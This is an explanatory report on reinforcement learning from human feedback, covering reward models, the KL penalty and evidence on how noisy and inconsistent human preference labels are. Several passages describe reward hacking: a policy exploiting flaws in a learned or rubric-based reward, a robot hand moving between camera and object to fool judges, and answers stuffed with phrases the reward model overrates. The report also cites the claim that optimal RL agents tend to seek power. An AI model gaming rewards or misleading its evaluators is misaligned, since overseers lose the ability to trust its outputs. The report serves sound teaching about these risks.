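# Practical difficulties with reinforcement learning from human feedback

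## How RLHF works and what it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network learns from those comparisons to give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models whose developers relied on RLHF.

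Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write one down for most of what a chatbot does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how hand-written rewards can go wrong even in simple games, where agents pile up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal or quit early to avoid losing points. There is no formula for a clear explanation or a tactful letter, but a person comparing two letters can usually tell which is better, and RLHF builds the reward from choices like that.

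### Tokens, weights and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training changes the weights. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

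To produce an answer, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In RL, a policy is a rule that gives each possible next move a probability. Here the policy is the model being trained, and the moves are tokens.

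### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning from preferences to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it work with large neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A reward network trained on these choices supplied the reward for everything else the agent did, so people judged less than 1% of its experience. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is far from clear how to write a reward for that by hand.

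Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gain, but correcting for length reduced the preference for them by only about 5%.

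Then Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended RLHF from one task to nearly everything customers were typing into OpenAI's test interface, including brainstorming, rewriting, questions and stories. They hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The three stages below are the ones Ouyang and colleagues used.

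### Supervised fine-tuning

Labelers write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and developers fine-tune the pretrained model to imitate those answers. Suppose one prompt is "Why does bread rise?" and a labeler writes three sentences about yeast, sugar and gas. Training raises the probability of each token in those sentences, given the tokens before it.

A model can learn a lot by imitating human demonstrations, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training treats inventing a fact the same as choosing a different synonym, since both depart from the labeler's text. It also teaches the model to copy careless demonstrations as well as good ones. Training on comparisons between outputs can correct both problems.

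Developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. This is the reference model, and it matters again in the RL stage.

### The reward model

The fine-tuned model now answers the bread question twice. Answer A explains that yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. Answer B credits only the heat of the oven. A labeler prefers A. The two answers and the label make a preference pair. Labelers can produce many pairs at once by ranking several answers. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

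To build the reward model, developers take a fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so developers have to choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set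 it so that the labelers' own demonstrations have an average score of 0.

Training the reward model means finding weights that minimize this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. $D$ is the collection of labeled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it, and the logarithm is natural. The loss on a pair is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

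Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5 before training. This gives the labeler's choice, A, a probability of 0.43 and a loss of 0.85. After training, the model scores A at 1.4 and B at 0.2, which raises the probability to 0.77 and lowers the loss to 0.26.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's error rate approaches zero as the difference in quality between two options grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this, so they included a 10% chance that a person responds at random, however large the difference. The losses that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues give for language models do not account for such random responses.

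### The RL stage

RL needs prompts but no further labels. The InstructGPT policy started as the supervised model. It sampled an answer (a rollout) for each of 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. An RL algorithm raises the probability of tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of tokens in the rest. The algorithm in both language-model papers was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

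The policy does not simply chase the score. The quantity that training maximizes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)$ means that the answer $y$ is a sample from the policy for prompt $x$. Both averages run over the training prompts. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are:

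$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they move apart. Developers choose the coefficient $\beta$, which sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for moving away from the reference. In practice, the software applies the penalty to each rollout separately, so the penalized reward of one answer is $r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$.

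In the bread example, the policy and the reference model are identical at the first step, so the log ratio is 0 and every answer keeps its full score. After several hundred updates, the policy samples a new answer, C, which the reward model scores at 2.0. The policy now gives C about 400 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the logarithm of 400 is about 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.6 and the penalized reward is 1.4. Another answer, D, is full of phrases that the reward model overrates. It scores 2.3, but its log ratio is 15, so its penalized reward is only 0.8 and training favors C. If the developers had set $\beta$ to 0.01, the penalized rewards would be 1.94 for C and 2.15 for D, and training would favor D.

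Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models trained with RL often start producing nonsense.

Ouyang and colleagues found that RL made their model worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They added another term to the objective, which mixed ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the RL updates. This reversed much of the decline, and labelers liked the model's outputs just as much.

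### Human preferences, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Every reward in the InstructGPT pipeline goes back to a person's choice. In 2026 developers also draw on two other sources.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs the model's code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they need almost no resources, return the same score every time, and give the policy fewer flaws to exploit than a learned score does. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

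AI feedback replaces the labeler with a language model. This judge model often works from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria such as "names the gas" or "stays under 100 words". It checks the answer against each criterion, and software combines the verdicts into a score. This extends RL to tasks no program can check, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), it also makes training depend strongly on the quality of the judge. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant kinds of supervision for tasks without automatic checks, and cites work in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better.

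The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further than most in replacing the learned reward model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in January 2025, its researchers used only rules that checked accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, reports that they did so because they had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale RL, where the policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than by giving better answers. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had also dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that rules cannot check. For these tasks, the policy itself judges the answers using rubrics, and RL trains it both to judge and to answer. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

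Developers still use human comparisons. *Kimi K2*, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), also ranks its own answers against rubrics, but its developers first taught it to judge using preference datasets, and some of the rubrics come from people. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it uses crowd workers for preference selection. Combining methods is common. *Thomson* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on preference pairs without RL, and then uses RL with a library of rewards. Other pipelines add a correctness check to a reward model's score, or use code to check the formal parts of an instruction and a language model to check the rest. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives examples of both.

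Strictly speaking, only training against people's comparisons is RLHF. But the RL stage works much the same whatever the source of the reward, so evidence about unstable training on mathematics or code is also relevant to RLHF. That evidence should be interpreted with some care because the reward is cleaner in those tasks.

### What a team must have

RLHF needs consistent labels. The reward model is trained to fit whatever choices the labelers made, so two labelers who disagree about which of two answers is better push the answers' scores in opposite directions.

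RLHF needs a reward model that scores new answers accurately. Answers C and D did not appear in any preference pair, and the policy produces more and more text of that kind as RL changes it. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep collecting comparisons on the latest policy and retrain the reward model, though most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models.

The RL loop has to stay stable while the policy changes at every step and the training data changes with it. It also requires several large models. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model (a network that predicts how much reward an answer will earn), all of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights even for their largest policy, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

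The team also needs access to the weights and to token probabilities. Each update changes the weights, and the KL penalty requires the probability of every sampled token under both the policy and the reference model. Companies with closed models don't release the weights, so outsiders can train those models only through whatever services those companies offer.

### Which problems are fixable

Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, with a small extra group for problems in training the reward model and policy together. They also marked each problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, or fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

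| Where it arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative labelers and getting good work from them; labelers' harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of the data; careless mistakes; labelers who see only part of the situation; a skewed choice of examples | People judge hard tasks badly; answers can mislead people; quality trades off against cost; rich feedback trades off against quick feedback |
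| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | A reward function captures one person's values poorly; a single function cannot represent a diverse society; reward models can generalize wrongly even from correct labels; optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | RL is hard to run effectively; attackers can exploit policies; biases of the pretrained model carry over; RL narrows the range of answers | Policies can fail in use even after perfect rewards in training; optimal RL agents tend to seek power |
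| Reward model and policy together | Each shifts the data the other learns from; fresh labels can come too early or too late | None |

Two examples from Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between tractable and fundamental problems. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and an object instead of grasping it. They count this problem as tractable because better views would help. In another, people who checked summaries with no time limit still missed more than half of the critical errors. They consider that problem fundamental, since more care from the same people would not fix it.

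Comparisons also lose information, even when the labeler is careful. Suppose one kind of answer is always worth 1, and another is worth 10, but labelers recognize its value only 40% of the time and think it is worth 0 otherwise. The second kind is worth at least 4 on average, but the first wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that fits those comparisons will score the first kind higher.

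Casper and colleagues class four of the five reward-model problems as fundamental. They class the instability of RL, its sensitivity to starting conditions and the difficulty of reproducing its results as tractable, which does not mean solved. They call the distinction soft, but DeepSeek's switch to rules fits their definition of a fundamental problem rather well, because its researchers stopped using a reward learned from people's comparisons in order to avoid reward hacking. This only partly avoids the problem for open-ended answers, since a judge with a rubric is another imperfect proxy for what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit it too.

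## How consistent human preference labels are

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often prefer different ones. In three of the papers that established RLHF for language models, average agreement ranged from 63% to 77%, compared with the 50% expected if labelers chose at random. How much this matters and what a developer can do about it depend on why the labelers disagreed.

### Four reasons for disagreement

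Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague who pads expense claims. Answer A lists reasons for and against, and answer B recommends reporting the colleague. One labeler prefers A and another prefers B.

Two labelers may disagree about which answer is better because one of them made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or skimming an answer and missing an error in it. The choice may also be so close that the same labeler would pick A one day and B another. Or the labelers may have read the instructions differently. If the instructions ask for the "more helpful" answer, one labeler may look for the more informative answer and another for the one that tells the user what to do. Finally, they may have different values. A labeler who thinks chatbots shouldn't give moral advice will probably still think so after a long discussion.

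Careless mistakes and day-to-day changes in an annotator's judgement are label noise in the strict sense, because the same person would answer differently if they judged the same comparison carefully several times. Annotators who disagree because they interpret a comparison differently or hold different values can each label consistently.

Collecting more labels per pair quickly reduces errors from slips. If each labeler independently errs 20% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Day-to-day changes in labelers' judgments also average out if different things sway different people, and the average correctly shows that the pair is nearly a tie. If the wording of a prompt sways everyone in the same direction, extra labels make the result look more certain without correcting the mistake.

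Collecting more labels doesn't correct a common misreading of the instructions. If 70% of labelers think "helpful" means "thorough", a thousand labels will still favor the more thorough answer, and the developer has to rewrite the instructions. When labelers disagree because their values differ, more labels measure the split more precisely but don't resolve it. Training then usually loses information about the split. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods treat a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote.

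Some direct evidence suggests that instructions affect how often annotators agree. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, researchers offered expert annotators $250 an hour and had three of them judge each example, but still had significant difficulty getting them to agree. After they improved the instructions, the share of unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Some of the original disagreement apparently came from annotators interpreting the question differently.

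There is less evidence on how people's labels change from day to day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were not very consistent on pairs where they had originally called one answer "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called an answer "much better". The sample is very small, but we would expect this pattern if people are unsure about close calls.

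Whether a disagreement over values is an error depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between labelers who extend the developers' judgement, those who provide evidence about some question, and those who exercise their own authority. Departing from the developers' judgement is a mistake if labelers are supposed to apply it, but not necessarily if they speak for the public.

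### Agreement rates and chance

Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers on a shared set of summaries, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. The labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On one subset, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent.

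Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of that data and hadn't taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took a looser approach, letting crowdworkers use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". They selected crowdworkers for the quality of their dialogues, regardless of whether their labels agreed with other people's. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. On about 320 test comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. This is low, especially because Bai and colleagues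 had already dropped every comparison where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference.

Raw percentages make all of these figures look better than they are. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If labelers choose each of two options equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

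Agreement rates can also be used to estimate how accurate each person is, if we assume that every pair has one right answer and that each person independently finds it with probability $q$. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Setting this equal to the observed agreement rate and solving for $q$ gives the last column below.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa, if chance is 50% | Implied accuracy of each person |
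|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | 72% | 0.44 | 83% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 | 84% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 | 87% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 | 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate labelers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 | 87% |
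| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 | 75% |

On this reading, which assumes that each pair has a single right answer, between one label in eight and one in four is wrong. That assumption is false for many pairs, but a result from Stiennon and colleagues allows a rough check. Where they had enough labels, they took the majority vote of three labelers, and agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If labelers and researchers were all independently right 83% of the time, agreement would rise to about 78%. If the disagreement came entirely from pairs on which everyone was guessing, majority voting wouldn't help. So a good part of the disagreement behaved like independent error. The check can't separate mistakes from minority tastes, though, because a majority vote removes both.

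Discussion increased agreement even more. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after talking the comparisons through. Some of the increase may be due to one colleague deferring to another. But deep differences in values rarely disappear so easily, so much of the disagreement about these summaries probably arose because one person had noticed something another had missed.

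Published rates also depend on what counts as agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems and could call a tie. They agreed 90% of the time if only opposite choices count as disagreement, and 44% of the time if ties also have to match. Correlations can make agreement look even higher. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 among nine people who rated 300 answers. A correlation gets close to 1 when everyone scores the bad answers low and the good ones high, so it is weak evidence that they would agree on which of two good answers is better.

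Several ordinary labelers together can come close to matching an expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Individual crowdworkers were less reliable, and their average kappa was 0.65 with the expert and 0.47 with each other. Pairwise agreement was 56% to 69% on contested topics and over 90% on clear ones. These figures come from labeling single items, so they may not apply to comparisons of chatbot answers.

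### When people disagree with themselves

Asking the same person twice is a more direct way to find unstable judgements, because their values and their reading of the instructions usually stay the same. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such judgements in two existing datasets. They start from Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Later work showed that people often construct a preference on the spot, and that describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" changes their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have spent years working on how to combine preferences without checking whether the labels express preferences at all.

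PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, where 1 is a perfect match, but accepted 0.7 in PluriHarms because nobody there had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

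By this definition, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Both rates include many cases where different scores make sense.

The researchers matched PRISM pairs by prompt but not by answer. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. Labelers are supposed to give different scores to different answers. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9% across 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold.

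The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Going by the definitions in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, a person scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Their stricter count, which excludes these cases, is 78 of 673, or 11.6%.

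The clearest evidence is the set of 44 pairs in PRISM where the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same and the scores still differed by 15 points or more. One person rated the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a correct answer about whether you can bury a geocache 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by hand:

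- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference, including "Hello" and the geocache.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next.
- Four were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 and then 1 for an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
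- One was a real but unsettled view.

This classification rests on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about an exchange, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They also examined only inconsistent pairs, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves when they see an identical answer again.

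The three PluriHarms pairs that asked for the same thing in different words show when averaging evens out individual inconsistency. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far apart, including one person who scored them 100 and 0, and the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. About 90 people rated each pair, so if the two requests really are equivalent, as one researcher judged, the 15-point gap is an effect of wording that more labelers would not remove.

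Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent people change the final labels. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's scores by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores varied as much within a theme as in a random set. People with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than people above it. They also simulated labeling teams by drawing five people for each prompt and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff between harmful and harmless. They report that removing the inconsistent people flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

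If inconsistent labelers are also more permissive, their errors don't cancel. But a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a labeler is inconsistent. Someone who gives a mild question about privacy a 5 and a request for stalking advice a 95 has widely varying scores within one theme, but is making a sensible distinction. The filter is also crude, because splitting people at the median removes half of them. Keeping only the consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, but keeping only the inconsistent half also flipped 11, so some of the flips may come from changing who votes.

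Both datasets contain scores, while RLHF usually relies on comparisons. A person in a generous mood may score both answers 20 points higher and still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Noise estimates for public datasets

Few preference datasets contain repeated items, so researchers also estimate noise from the labels alone. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for five public datasets to motivate a training method that resists noise.

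| Dataset | Labels from | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected, and SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

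The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source library that uses a method called confident learning. A classifier trains on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest. For each label, the method averages the probability that the classifier gives that label on the examples that have it, and uses the average as a threshold. Suppose the average for answers labeled "good" is 0.7. If an answer is labeled "bad" but the classifier gives it a 0.8 probability of being good, the method flags it.

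A flag therefore means that a classifier assigned the label a low probability. The labeler may have made a mistake, but they may also have an uncommon preference or have noticed a factual error that the classifier missed.

HH-RLHF has a further problem. Pan and colleagues use labels for single answers, and their 321,600 samples are about twice the 162,000 or so comparisons in the original dataset. This suggests that they split each pair and labeled the preferred answer good and the rejected one bad. But a decent answer would be preferred to nonsense and rejected in favor of an excellent answer, so its label depends on the other answer in the pair, which isn't part of the classifier's input. Suppose that labelers make no mistakes, that answers are paired at random, and that the classifier measures the quality of each answer exactly. Confident learning would still flag 11% of the labels as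 wrong, though all of them are correct. If the classifier couldn't predict the labels at all, about half of them would be flagged, which is close to the figure for SHP.

HelpSteer's labels come from scores that people gave each answer separately, which are much easier to predict from the answer alone. The gap between 4% and 39% therefore reflects the kind of label as well as its quality, and doesn't show that HH-RLHF has ten times as many errors. The 39% also doesn't confirm the 37% disagreement between crowdworkers and researchers, because under the simple model above, 37% disagreement implies that each person is wrong about 25% of the time.

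### Biases that labelers share

Confident learning also misses any mistake that labelers make predictably. If they all favor longer answers, the classifier learns to predict that preference and flags the labels that don't fit it as likely errors. Agreement rates don't reveal these mistakes either, because a shared bias raises agreement.

Stiennon and colleagues made a small measurement of length bias in people. Labelers improved summaries with minimal edits, and other people chose between the original and edited versions. They preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit shortened the summary. Some of these edits may have removed details that readers wanted, so bias may not explain all of the difference.

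People also reward answers that look well sourced. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work, though they could have discovered this by clicking. Taking a majority vote wouldn't correct this error if the voters didn't click the links either.

Using language models instead of people makes labels more consistent, but not necessarily better. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two language models comparing pairs of research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people, but each model matched the human verdicts only about 64% of the time. Language models also have their own biases. When the researchers reversed the order of the two ideas, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on significance and clarity in about a quarter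 of cases.

### Easy pairs, averaging and screening

Many comparisons are easy, and labelers agree more on these. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and Stiennon and colleagues found agreement of about 85% when their best labelers made the easiest comparisons. Agreement fell to about 65% when their weakest labelers made the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from a single RL policy. Developers need comparisons of this kind if they keep collecting labels on the latest model. Bai and colleagues also found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers were good, though they note that this may be partly because the dataset contained few such answers.

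Random error averages out, as the experiment with three labelers suggests. Even with one label per pair, training a reward model on thousands of similar pairs can reduce the effect of some of this error. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more comparisons. Averaging does not remove errors that lean in one direction, such as the preference for dead links. The finding that inconsistent people are more permissive about harm may be another example, though it rests on a questionable measure of inconsistency.

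The evidence for screening out inattentive labelers is mixed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior, so careless work is common enough to be worth catching. But Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labelers with poor agreement did not improve their reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict who will be. In their model of the PluriHarms data, differences between harm themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as differences between people.

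They recommend showing labelers 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who is guessing but not to rank competent labelers. If a person's true consistency is 80%, a test with 20 repeats will often give a result anywhere from 65% to 95%. Pooling the repeats across people can show which kinds of questions get unstable answers. Because inconsistency varies so much by theme, rewriting or dropping those questions may help more than replacing the labelers.

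## What noisy labels do to the reward model

Some of the labels used to train a reward model are wrong. Random errors shrink the differences between the model's scores but usually leave the better answer with the higher score. Errors that follow a pattern can teach the model to prefer the worse answer.

### Random flips

Suppose careful labelers would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and random mistakes reverse a share $e$ of the labels. A vote for A is then either a correct label from someone who prefers A or a reversed label from someone who prefers B, so A wins at the rate

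$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$, but closer to it.

If the true preference rate for A is $p = 0.9$ and a fraction $e = 0.2$ of labels are flipped, the labels favor A at a rate of $p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference rate $p$ corresponds to a score gap of $\log[p/(1-p)]$, which is 2.20 for 0.9 and 1.05 for 0.74. The reward model still scores A higher, but by less than half as much as it should.

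Large gaps shrink the most. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap when 99% of careful labelers would choose A falls from 4.60 to 1.35, and no gap can exceed 1.39. A clearly better answer therefore scores almost as high as an overwhelmingly better one. In the RL stage, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$, so smaller scores keep the policy closer to the reference model unless developers rescale them or lower $\beta$.

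Random flips also make labels less informative. Detecting a slight preference through 20% flips takes about 2.8 times as many labels, because the flips reduce the preference's distance from 50% to 0.6 times its original size, and $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend kept its shape but fitted slightly less well, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise would take more comparisons.

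Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped up to 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models on them. The average score gap halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for a model with 86 million weights, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion. The formula above gives 25% for small gaps and less for large ones, so it is only a rough guide to real networks. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, hardly changed at first. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a developer who tracks only accuracy can miss a large loss of signal.

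Label noise changed the models' preferences as well as weakening them. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped, perhaps because length is easier to learn from noisy labels than accuracy or tone.

Which labels Wu flipped also mattered. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This result comes from a single dataset, and it is surprising because one might expect the clearest pairs to carry most of the information. If it holds elsewhere, it is bad news, because people label close pairs least consistently.

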